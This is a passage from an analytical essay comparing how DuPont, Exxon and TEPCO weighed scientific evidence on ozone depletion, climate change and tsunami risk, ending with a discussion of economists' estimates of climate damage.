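The protocol was designed to grow stricter, a strategy that *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) describes as starting small and progressively strengthening. Article 6, quoted in an early report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires governments to review the limits from 1990 onwards, at least every four years. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts on the science, the environment, technology and economics. The experts' advice went directly to the governments, with no political editing.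 A government that doubted the danger in 1987 could accept a 50 percent cut without conceding that a ban would be necessary, and one that wanted a ban knew the question would come up again within three years.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont says it followed the science. It later told Congress that its phase-out was a voluntary decision made more than two years ahead of the London agreement. That is correct, but the decision came six months after the Montreal Protocol, which already required a large cut. One DuPont manager testified that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, because the company had decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. A manager at ICI, a rival producer, also saw the announcement as no great change.

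Substitutes made a phase-out possible, but their availability does not explain its timing. In a teaching case, the business school INSEAD (2026) asks why DuPont did not turn to innovation in the early 1970s, when the damage first came to light. By 1980 the company had identified several alternative compounds. It wrote in 1986 that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years, and that neither customers nor regulators had given it a reason to do so. The prospect of regulation had changed a great deal since 1980, with little change in the chemistry.

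Regulation would also make the substitutes profitable. After the American restrictions on sprays, producers had too much capacity, and for more than a decade the price of CFCs did not rise faster than inflation. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill and capital to make them. Buyers would hardly notice, because even at ten times the price, replacing $2 worth of CFCs in a $500 refrigerator would add $18, or less than 4 percent. But a company that switched alone would lose its customers to rivals who still sold CFCs, and a limit on every producer removed that danger.

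A DuPont manager explained the commercial logic in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*: "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle." *Du Pont*, a critical case study by environmental campaigners, accuses the company of planning all along to control the market for replacements. But in the early 1980s DuPont was uncertain about those replacements and cut their funding, which does not fit such a plan very well.

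DuPont wanted an international treaty because it feared American regulation. Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group believed that strict national rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The company had already lost sales to Europe when the United States restricted sprays on its own, and its support for the protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. The compromise was also slower than the ten-year transition the EPA had proposed. DuPont had hoped for 20 to 30 years.

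The protocol protected its members' producers in another way, through trade. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that stayed outside, and the treaty provided for later restrictions on products that contained them. Suppose a country would gain $10 million a year by staying out and making CFCs freely, but would lose $40 million in trade if every other country were a member. If a fraction *p* of its trade is with members, it should join when

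40*p* > 10, which means *p* > 1/4.

Each new member raises *p* for everyone still outside, so membership can spread even among governments that don't think CFCs are dangerous. Nearly every country joined. The trade ban probably helped, but the London agreement also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, so we can't tell from the high membership alone how much the ban contributed.

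These explanations are hard to separate because each would have led DuPont to the same decision in March 1988. The timing is the strongest evidence for the scientific explanation, since DuPont acted within days of the panel's report. The commercial explanation better accounts for the decision's low cost.

The dispute about HCFCs is a partial test because DuPont's commercial interest conflicted with protecting the ozone layer. HCFCs are substitutes that destroy less ozone than CFCs but still destroy some. DuPont planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with them and argued against limits. Congress imposed limits anyway in 1990, and by 1991 DuPont accepted that the most harmful HCFCs needed regulation. DuPont reasonably argued on environmental grounds that customers would keep using CFCs for longer without HCFCs. Even so, it was more wary of regulation when it hoped to sell the chemical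 being regulated.

### Industry engineers on the treaty's panels

To decide how fast to cut CFCs, governments needed to know which uses engineers could replace, with what, and how soon. Atmospheric scientists could not tell them. Companies held much of this knowledge and had little reason to share it with regulators.

In 1979, the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25 percent at any price. A National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50 percent the same year. Both had surveyed or interviewed people in industry. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, recounts these studies in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002) and writes that supporters of larger cuts lacked the technical authority to rebut the industry's claims.

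The protocol's technology panel, which began work late in 1988, recruited mainly engineers from companies that used CFCs. It had a separate working group for each type of use, such as refrigeration, solvents and foam. Its organisers excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction.

According to Parson, companies sent good engineers because the treaty had already committed them to large cuts and they needed help. The panel gave engineers from competing companies legal protection to work on the same problem, and no single company could have assembled as much expertise. Members of the groups also had opposing interests. A company that sold a substitute wanted a quick transition, while one that had to refit its factory wanted a slow one. Each knew enough to challenge the other's claims.

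The panel often reported that companies could cut further and faster than people had thought. Parson found that these judgements usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious. Within 15 years, the treaty's members had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 percent, far more than the experts of 1979 had thought possible.

That is good evidence that industry engineers improved the assessments, though it does not isolate their contribution. The 1979 studies described what was feasible with the technology of the time and without a treaty. The panel's engineers also helped make their own forecasts come true by finding new ways to replace CFCs and teaching them to others in their industries. Parson, who wanted to apply the same method to climate change, gives an overall verdict on the panel's judgements without counting how many were right.

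In the electronics industry, for example, DuPont expected circuit board makers to wait for its replacement for CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. Instead, they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. As the robustness argument predicts, the users' knowledge added options that an assessment based only on what CFC producers knew would have missed.

The order of events mattered here too. Parson reports that when companies believed they could still block further controls, few took the work seriously and the reports were weak. When a judgement could make or ruin a particular company, its engineers withheld information. Industry knowledge was most useful once a binding commitment had made delay less attractive. The commitment also gave companies a fixed target, which had helped players cooperate in the laboratory games.

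### Exxon's private projections

Exxon had access to good climate science, much of it produced by its own staff. In 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black warned the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate the company's forecasts were.

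Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications and found 16 temperature projections dated between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic colleagues. They compared each projection with the temperatures observed from the year of publication to 2019, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. They counted a projection as accurate if its trend was statistically indistinguishable from the observed one.

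By this standard, 10 of the 16 projections (63 percent) were accurate. Some documents contained several projections for different levels of emissions. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83 percent) were accurate. A second test measured warming relative to the increase in greenhouse gases, so that a model did not fail merely because its author had misjudged future emissions. On this test, 75 percent were accurate by either count.

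A forecast with wide error bars can pass such a test easily, so the study's skill scores are more informative. They compare a projection's error with the error of a forecast of no warming:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of a "no change" forecast).

If the world warmed by 0.18 degrees Celsius per decade and a model predicted 0.20, the model's error would be 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the "no change" forecast, giving it a skill of 89 percent. Exxon's projections had an average skill of 67 percent. The one from 1977 scored 22 percent, and the best, from 1985, scored 99. Eighteen models by academic and government scientists, which other researchers had assessed earlier, averaged 69 percent.

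| | Exxon's projections | Academic and government models |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, announced in 1995 that researchers had detected it.

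Because Exxon's projections were so close to those of other scientists, publishing them more prominently would hardly have made climate assessments more accurate. Combining an average of 0.20 degrees with one of 0.19 barely changes the estimate, and company scientists had developed many of the models with academics, so the errors were probably correlated. But an open acknowledgement from Exxon might have changed how seriously politicians and other companies took the estimate.

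### Public statements and the dispute about them

In 2015 Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, "because the models simply are not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3 degrees. Publicly stressing more uncertainty than one's own analysis supports, in order to delay action, is a form of strategic doubt. An internal Exxon memo from 1988 recommended emphasising the uncertainty in the science. A 1980 Exxon communications plan, which Supran quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, suggests a possible motive. It said the research mattered to the company because governments might one day limit the burning of fossil fuels.

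Single quotations can mislead, so Supran and Oreskes (2017) systematically compared 187 documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They recorded whether each one acknowledged that global warming is real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both or took no position. For public statements, they used opinion-style advertisements that Mobil and later ExxonMobil had placed in the *New York Times*. Their Los Angeles Times article *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) reports that 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, while 12 percent of the advertisements did and another 81 percent expressed doubt.

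These percentages leave out documents that took no position. Supran and Oreskes's 2020 addendum gives the full counts and covers many more advertisements.

| Documents | Total | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertisements, 1989–2004 | 457 | 39 | 8 (21%) |
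| Advertisements, all years | 1,448 | 61 | 23 (38%) |

Vijay Swarup, Exxon's vice president for research, replied for the company in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Swarup, 2020), which criticised the original study's method. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports his main objections, though the outlet had published some of the internal documents and was a party to the dispute.

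Swarup's best objection is that the study compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal documents. The two were separate companies before 1999, so a contradiction between them does not make Exxon inconsistent. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answer by citing a 1983 Mobil report. It described estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3 degrees, and warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. The report also noted considerable scientific uncertainty, so it is weaker evidence than Exxon's projections. Swarup's objection is weaker against the merged company's own statements. In 2000 ExxonMobil advertised that climate models were unreliable, although it employed the scientists who had built some of the accurate ones.

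Swarup also objected that the study covered less than 3 percent of the advertisements and that the campaign group Greenpeace had selected them. Supran and Oreskes replied that most of the others had nothing to do with climate. Their larger search found 13 more advertisements from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of warming. The share expressing doubt in those years was 72 percent instead of 81, and over all years it was 51 percent. They say the results reinforce their finding. The contrast with the scientific papers is far too large to be chance, but it is smaller than in the original figures.

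Both sides had interests in the outcome. ExxonMobil paid for the review Swarup cited, which criticised the 2017 study. The Rockefeller Family Fund supported the study, and Supran and Oreskes have since given expert input to some lawsuits against oil companies. They also classified the advertisements themselves, and borderline cases left room for judgement.

Exxon's private and public documents differed less on how serious the warming would be. Of 17 internal documents that addressed this, six acknowledged serious effects and eight mixed acknowledgement with doubt. Of the advertisements from 1989 to 2004 that addressed it, two thirds expressed only doubt. Exxon's scientists were thus much more certain that the planet would warm than they were about the effects.

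The documents show what Exxon's scientists reported and that managers received it, but they don't prove what the executives believed. A chief executive might have read the 1982 projection and sincerely distrusted it, especially since accepting it would have been costly. Whether or not the executives believed it, better communication of the science would not have closed the gap, because Exxon's managers already had an accurate account from people they employed.

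Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, found that the company later began to write about the "risk" of climate change and consumers' "demand" for energy. A company that mentions risk in an advertisement may appear to share the scientists' concern while leaving open whether fossil fuels cause climate change.

### Substitutes, producers and enforcement

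Until 1986 DuPont, like Exxon, stressed uncertainty, asked for more research and warned of lost jobs. After committing to substitutes, it stressed the dangers of delay instead, and in 1991 it urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. The evidence had become stronger, which justified part of the change, but DuPont also now stood to gain from regulation. Exxon never had a comparable reason to want limits on oil.

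| | CFCs | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of substitutes | High per kilogram, but a small part of a product's price | High for much of the economy when the warnings came |
| Who would sell them | Largely the same companies | Largely other companies |
| Main producers | Fewer than six | Many, including state-owned companies |
| Enforcement | Binding limits and trade bans on non-members | No comparable trade bans in the UN climate treaties |

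A company's own position probably depends most on who sells the substitutes. DuPont could close its CFC business and open a more profitable one with the same chemists and customers. An oil company that accepted strict limits would have lost the value of its reserves, and its skill in drilling would have given it little advantage in making solar panels.

The small number of producers made agreement easier because a few companies could decide most of the market's future and watch one another. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the costs of replacing CFCs were spread thinly over many buyers, so few had reason to resist. The costs of addressing climate change fall heavily on particular industries, which gives them strong reasons to resist, while the benefits are spread across the whole world.

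Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, since substitutes, producers and enforcement all favoured the ozone treaty at once, but they do suggest where to look for allies. Maxwell and Briscoe note that some companies in an industry often stand to gain more from a regulation than others, and recommend that environmentalists seek out the likely winners. Parson thought in 2002 that the ozone panels' method could work for parts of the climate problem, such as more efficient vehicles and appliances or industrial gases that trap a great deal of heat. He thought some companies might take part just to find measures that would save them money even without a price on emissions, but he considered existing or expected regulation the strongest motive. Even a price of a few dollars per tonne of carbon, he thought, would matter a great deal to some businesses.

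## Tsunami estimates at three Japanese nuclear plants

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs once the evidence was good enough, and it judged for itself when that was. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) could similarly judge for itself when the evidence about tsunamis was good enough to act on. In 2002 a committee of government seismologists concluded that a large tsunami could originate off the coast of Fukushima, where TEPCO ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO was still waiting for further research on that conclusion when a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down.

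### The 2002 assessment

The Pacific floor slides beneath northeastern Japan along the Japan Trench, which runs parallel to the coast. *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002) is the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's long-term assessment of earthquakes along this trench. The government created the Headquarters after the 1995 Kobe earthquake to get seismologists' findings to the people who plan for disasters.

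The assessment covers events including tsunami earthquakes, in which the fault slips more slowly than usual, so people on land may feel only weak shaking before a very large wave arrives. The Headquarters' earthquake committee counted three near the trench in about 400 years, two off the Sanriku coast in the north (1611 and 1896) and one off the Boso peninsula in the south (1677). The 1896 tsunami killed about 22,000 people. The committee knew of no tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima, which lies between Sanriku and Boso.

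It still concluded that the next such earthquake could occur anywhere along the 800 kilometres of the trench. The plate boundary has the same structure throughout, and three earthquakes are too few to show that only certain parts of it can produce them.

To estimate the probability, the committee assumed that these earthquakes strike at random, at a constant average rate. If one occurs every *T* years on average, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

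1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

Three earthquakes in 400 years give an average interval, *T*, of about 133 years and a 20 percent chance of an earthquake in 30 years. But each earthquake breaks only about 200 kilometres of the trench, a quarter of its length, so any one stretch should break about once in 530 years. The committee put the chance of that happening in 30 years at about 6 percent. This figure is less well known than the 20 percent, but it was more relevant to the owner of a single plant.

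*予測されたにもかかわらず被害想定から外された巨大津波* (2017), an article from the science journal *Kagaku* that defends the assessment, argues that the middle of the trench had probably gone without a tsunami earthquake by chance. If each of three earthquakes is equally likely to strike any of four stretches, the chance that all three miss a given stretch is (3/4)³, or 42 percent. Four centuries without a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima were therefore only weak evidence that none could happen there. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that one could happen there should, on that evidence alone, have lowered the figure only to about 30 percent.

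### A grade of C

In March 2003 the committee published confidence grades for its estimates, from A (high) to D (low). The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *プレートの沈み込みに伴う大地震に関する長期評価の信頼度について* explains the grades. The estimate of the tsunami earthquake's size received an A, and the estimates of its location and probability each received a C ("somewhat low").

The committee set these grades largely by counting known earthquakes. When an earthquake could strike anywhere in a region, its location got a C if one to three similar events were known, and its probability got a C if two to four were known. A C meant that the committee had few data, not that 20 percent was too high. The committee warned that new knowledge could change such a figure greatly, and the change could go in either direction. After the 2011 disaster, it raised the estimate to 30 percent (The Japan Times, 2011).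 With a fourth earthquake in 400 years, the same formula gives 26 percent, which becomes 30 under the committee's rounding.

According to the *Kagaku* article, the grades began after the minister for disaster management approached the education minister, whose ministry housed the Headquarters. A Cabinet Office official then asked the Headquarters to indicate how far people could rely on its estimates when making balanced decisions. The request was fair, since it came from those who would have to spend money based on the estimates, but a C grade also gave an official reason to wait to anyone reluctant to spend it.

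### A method based on past tsunamis

Japan's power companies estimated tsunamis by a different method, which the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in February 2002, five months before the assessment. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022), a judgment on whether the state was liable for the accident, describes how it works:

1. Choose the past tsunami that had the greatest effect on the site.
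2. Build a model of the fault that best reproduces the high-water marks it left on the coast.
3. Run the model many times, varying its conditions within a reasonable range.
4. Design the plant for the run that affects the site most.

The repeated runs add a margin of safety, but only around earthquakes already in the records. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2011) later described the method's starting point as the largest past earthquake with reliable evidence. Nuclear Engineering International notes that there were no data on past tsunamis for the sea off Fukushima, and so no source to model. TEPCO originally designed the plant for a water level of 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The new method gave a level of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, and TEPCO responded by raising pumps and making buildings more watertight.

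In 1997, seven ministries and agencies had already told local government planners to compare the largest tsunami on record with the largest that seismologists thought possible, and to prepare for the higher one. The engineers' method gave no weight to earthquakes that nobody had recorded, while the seismologists assumed that such earthquakes could happen unless there was a reason they couldn't.

### TEPCO's calculation and its decision

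In 2002 the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to simulate a powerful tsunami at the plant. TEPCO declined, according to a former official's written testimony reported by The Japan Times (2018). Guidelines issued in September 2006 required nuclear plants to remain safe in any tsunami it was appropriate to assume, even an extremely rare one, and the regulator told companies to check their existing plants.

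For this check, a TEPCO affiliate combined the two approaches. It moved the fault model of the 1896 earthquake to the sea off Fukushima, as the 2002 assessment implied it should, and then varied the model by the engineers' method. Around April 2008 it reported that the highest wave would reach 15.707 metres above sea level at the southeastern edge of the site. The main reactor buildings stood at 10 metres, and the water near Unit 4's reactor building would be about 2.6 metres deep.

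TEPCO's engineers began to study countermeasures. One of them, Makoto Takao, later testified that the company's probabilistic study had put the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. He said designers had to account for earthquake risks of that size, so he thought the company should adopt the 2002 assessment. On 31 July 2008 the executive Sakae Muto decided to commission research first, so TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment and took no immediate measures.

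A TEPCO chronology (2011) also shows that in 2008 the company received a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami of 869 and made a preliminary calculation of the tsunami's height at the plant. This warning came from a real event, so it was closer to the kind of evidence the engineers' method accepted.

By March 2011 TEPCO had built nothing to stop a 15-metre wave. The earthquake that month had a magnitude of 9.0 and ruptured an area of fault about 450 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide, while the 2002 assessment was based on an area of 200 by 50 kilometres. The tsunami surrounded the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 with water up to 5.5 metres deep and disabled their emergency generators.

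### How far the experts disagreed

In the financial year in which TEPCO made its decision, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers surveyed experts on the 2002 assessment's central claim. It published the results in *ロジックツリーの重みのアンケート結果(平成20年度)* (2014). The society sent the questionnaire to 34 members and secretaries of its tsunami committee and to five outside experts. Thirty-four people replied, but only 10 to 28 answered each question. Respondents divided a total weight of 1 among competing views, and the society counted each seismologist's answer four times.

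| Where large tsunami earthquakes can occur near the trench | Weight |
|---|---|
| Only where they are known to have occurred | 0.40 |
| Anywhere, but with less slip in the south | 0.35 |
| Anywhere, with as much slip in the south as in the north | 0.25 |

This is good evidence for the executives' claim that the experts disagreed. The view that such an earthquake could not happen off Fukushima received the largest single weight. TEPCO's figure of 15.7 metres assumed that an earthquake as large as the one in 1896 could happen there, and that view received the least support.

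The doubters also had scientific reasons. Large tsunami earthquakes had occurred in places with no ordinary magnitude 8 earthquakes closer to land, which suggested that these places were special. The northern part of the trench contains a wedge of soft sediment, which one study estimated could make a tsunami 50 to 80 percent larger. Surveys had found no such wedge in the south.

Even so, the experts gave a combined weight of 0.60 to views that allowed for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Multiplying this by the committee's 6 percent gives a chance of about 3.6 percent in 30 years. For an earthquake as powerful as the one in 1896, the figure is 1.5 percent. The disagreement was a good reason to lower the estimate, but not to nearly zero.

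In *Fukushima power plant operator 'knew of need to protect against tsunami'*, McCurry reports TEPCO's defence in court. The company argued that the 2008 estimate would not have led it to improve the plant's defences, because even experts differed on how to estimate the size of an earthquake. That disagreement explains why TEPCO wanted more research, but not why the plant could go without extra protection in the meantime.

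When all these experts answered questions about the size of tsunami earthquakes near the trench, the largest magnitude they could choose was 8.6. The 2011 earthquake released about four times as much energy as an earthquake of that magnitude. The seismologists had corrected one omission in the engineers' method, as the robustness argument predicts, but both groups shared the larger error of working within too narrow a range.

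### Tokai Daini and Onagawa

Two other nuclear plants on the same coast survived the tsunami. Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, belongs to the Japan Atomic Power Company. After Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. It finished the wall in September 2010 but had not sealed every opening when the tsunami struck six months later. The water flooded the pump that cooled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept running and the reactor shut down safely.

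Onagawa, to the north, belongs to Tohoku Electric. When the company planned the plant around 1970, a survey of historical records suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, argued for much higher ground and cited the Jogan tsunami. The company built at 14.8 metres, and all three reactors shut down safely in 2011.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Tokai Daini | Onagawa |
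|---|---|---|---|
| Ground level at the main buildings | 10 m | 8 m | 14.8 m |
| Approximate height of the water in 2011 | 15.5 m | 5.4 m | 13 m |

These outcomes are a poor test of the three companies' judgement. A wave of 5.4 metres would not have reached the main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi. Water at 15.5 metres would have flooded a site as high as Onagawa's, though by less than a metre if the ground had not sunk. The ground at Onagawa sank by about a metre, which left very little margin.

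Tohoku Electric also chose its site about thirty years before the 2002 assessment, so the choice of Onagawa is not evidence of how a company should have responded to that assessment. Hirai made his case before construction, when a company can still choose higher ground, whereas in 2008 TEPCO already had six reactors in place and would have needed a sea wall or major changes to its buildings. Hirai's story became famous only after 2011, and people are less likely to retell an internal argument for a precaution that a plant never needed.

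Tokai Daini is the more useful comparison because its owner acted in the same years as TEPCO. The wave was higher than the old wall, so the extra 1.2 metres of wall height probably saved the other pumps. The company protected the equipment it most needed without first settling how large a tsunami could be.

### What the inquiries and courts concluded

The inquiries criticised TEPCO, and International House of Japan (2026) summarises several of them. The Japanese parliament's investigation found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO". The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, suggested in 2012 that a habit of questioning assumptions might have helped the company cope with the tsunami. In 2014 the US National Research Council called the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor.

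Japanese courts reached different conclusions, partly because they were answering different legal questions.

| Date | Court | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Were three executives guilty of criminal negligence? | Not guilty |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Was the state liable to residents? | No |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Did five executives owe TEPCO damages? | Four owed 13.3 trillion yen |
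| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Should the criminal acquittals stand? | Yes, for the two surviving defendants |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Should the 2022 award of damages stand? | No |

TEPCO's shareholders had brought the damages case on the company's behalf. Fortune (2022) reports that the executives argued that the 2002 assessment was unreliable and that they could not have foreseen the tsunami. The district court rejected their argument. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found "a considerable scientific reliability" in the assessment because the country's leading researchers had compiled it. The court also held that operators had a duty to prevent a nuclear accident, even if the possibility was remote, because one could lead to the collapse of the country.

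The High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the judges thought TEPCO should have respected the assessment but did not consider it strong enough to require action. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

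Both courts considered the same assessment and calculation. As the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* explains, they disagreed mainly about how reliable the assessment was. The district court required less evidence to justify action because of how severe an accident could be. The High Court found the evidence too weak to oblige the executives to act at once.

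The criminal case had ended three months earlier, on 5 March 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro. The case against the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, ended with his death, as CNIC's *News Watch* reports. The acquittals leave open whether the executives managed the risk well, because they show only that prosecutors did not prove a crime.

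### Would acting on the estimate have prevented the accident?

In the lawsuit against the state, the Supreme Court based its decision on this question. The majority reasoned that if the regulator had acted on the 2002 assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall for the tsunami it had calculated. That tsunami would have come over the southeastern edge of the site, so the wall would have been strongest there. In 2011 the water also came in from the east, and the flood near the buildings was about twice as deep as calculated. The majority concluded that an accident would probably have happened anyway.

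One of the judges, Koichi Kusano, considered the reverse case, in which the smaller, predicted tsunami hit an unprotected plant. He thought the reactors would probably have survived, but only with some luck. On the day of the earthquake, for example, Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor and Unit 3 happened to be drawing power from Unit 2. Hiroyuki Kanno, another judge who agreed with the result, still felt TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to examine the assessment.

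The majority's argument depends on the assumption that a wall would have been the only protection. The majority found that before 2011 engineers did not generally think a wall needed a second line of defence, such as watertight rooms for electrical equipment. Yet Nuclear Engineering International lists making buildings watertight among the steps TEPCO took after 2002. Such work might have kept some emergency power running even if water came over the wall, had it been done to a higher standard. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented and would have held the state liable. He thought the law required the minister to act promptly on the latest science to prevent even extremely rare disasters.

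### Who decided what counted as enough proof

From 2002, TEPCO had a second opinion that pointed to a hazard its own method did not include. TEPCO chose which question to study, whom to ask and what to do about the plant while it waited. It would have to pay for any sea wall, and it was also deciding how much evidence it needed before it had to build one.

Suppose that a wall costs 50 billion yen and would prevent an accident costing 13.3 trillion yen, the amount in the 2022 ruling. The wall is then worth building if it removes an accident risk of more than about 0.4 percent over its lifetime. The experts' answers in 2008 imply a 1.5 percent chance that an earthquake like the one in 1896 would occur off Fukushima within 30 years. TEPCO's own study implies at most a 0.3 percent chance that a wave would exceed 10 metres in the same period. These figures measure slightly different things, since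 not every such earthquake would send a wave that high to the plant. But only the first would justify the wall, so whoever chooses the estimate can determine the decision.

TEPCO also stood to bear only part of the total loss. Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable for accidents even when they are not at fault, but it requires them to arrange only 120 billion yen of insurance or similar cover per site, and the state can help with the rest. After the accident, the state provided TEPCO with about 10 trillion yen. For an owner that expects to bear only 500 billion yen of the loss, the wall is worth its cost only if the risk is above 10 percent, so the owner could accept the committee's estimate of 6 percent and still decide not to build it.

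TEPCO also requested the research without saying in advance how it would act on the result. If the engineers had reported after three years that experts were split 60 to 40, the company could have decided that this was still not enough to act on.

Even without knowing who was right about the trench, the regulator could have required TEPCO to protect the plant against a 15.7-metre wave until research showed that this was unnecessary. TEPCO would then have had a reason to finish the research quickly, because it would have paid for any delay. Instead, people living near the plant bore the risk while the research went on.

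## Climate loss estimates used by insurers and banks

TEPCO could choose which tsunami estimate to act on, and that choice could determine whether a sea wall was worth building. Insurers and banks face a similar choice about climate change, but they seldom produce the estimates themselves. Insurers buy models from specialist firms, and central banks have taken a formula from an academic paper. An error in a shared model or formula therefore affects everyone who uses it. Many of these estimates come from economists, who are not business leaders but who influence how much businesses and governments expect to lose.

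### Nineteen experts on the cost of warming

The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, an early computer model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The original version used the formula

*d* = 0.0133 (Δ*T*/3)²,

where Δ*T* is the rise in global temperature in degrees Celsius and *d* is the share of world output lost. At 3 degrees the loss is 1.33 percent, and at 6 degrees it is 5.32 percent. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) explain in *Climate Change Policy* where the 1.33 came from. Nordhaus had calculated a loss of 0.25 percent for the United States. He raised it to 1 percent to allow for damage he could not measure, then added a third because many other countries depend more on farming and can adapt less. Most of the figure was therefore his own judgement.

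For *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994), Nordhaus then interviewed ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. He asked them to estimate the economic loss in three futures: 3 degrees of warming by 2090, 6 degrees by 2175, and 6 degrees by 2090. For each future, they gave a best guess, a low value that they thought the loss had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Eighteen of the nineteen completed this part. The table shows their average best guesses for two of the futures.

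| Loss of world output | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mainly economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 respondents | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists in Nordhaus's survey expected roughly nine times the loss that mainstream economists did. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), a critique of this literature, puts the gap at thirty times. That figure does not match the respondents' best guesses of the loss, but it may refer to their estimates of the chance of a very severe loss, which Nordhaus also asked for.

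The gap between the disciplines is based on very few answers. The natural scientists' averages match the answers of two respondents, who expected losses of 21 and 5 percent at 3 degrees of warming. Another climate scientist refused to answer and was amazed that economists would estimate losses from global average temperature alone. The environmental economists' averages match three respondents, who gave 16.3, 1.9 and 1.5 percent, so one economist expected far larger losses than one of the natural scientists. The survey is good evidence that experts disagreed enormously, but it can't reliably measure the gap between their professions.

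Nordhaus later tested his model against the answers after dropping the three highest and the three lowest. At 3 degrees of warming, this cuts the average estimated loss from 3.6 to 1.8 percent. It also removed every answer from a natural scientist, although trimming normally protects an average from only one or two extreme answers. In the pike study, taking the median could also remove a link that only one group had drawn.

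Roughgarden and Schneider restored the missing answers by combining all 18 experts' low, middle and high values into a single probability distribution. They drew a thousand damage formulas from it and ran DICE with each one to find the carbon tax that best balanced costs and damage. In the original model, the best tax in 1995 was $5 per ton of carbon. Across the thousand runs, the median was $23 and the mean was $40, and one run in twenty produced a tax of $193 or more.

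The experts' higher average damage estimate explains only about a third of the difference between $5 and $40. The rest arose because the best tax rises faster than the damage does. Suppose the tax should be proportional to the square of the loss, and two experts expect losses of 1 and 5 percent. Their average of 3 percent implies a tax of 9 units. Calculated separately, their taxes are 1 and 25 units, which average 13. Averaging the experts' opinions before calculating the tax therefore understates the case for caution.

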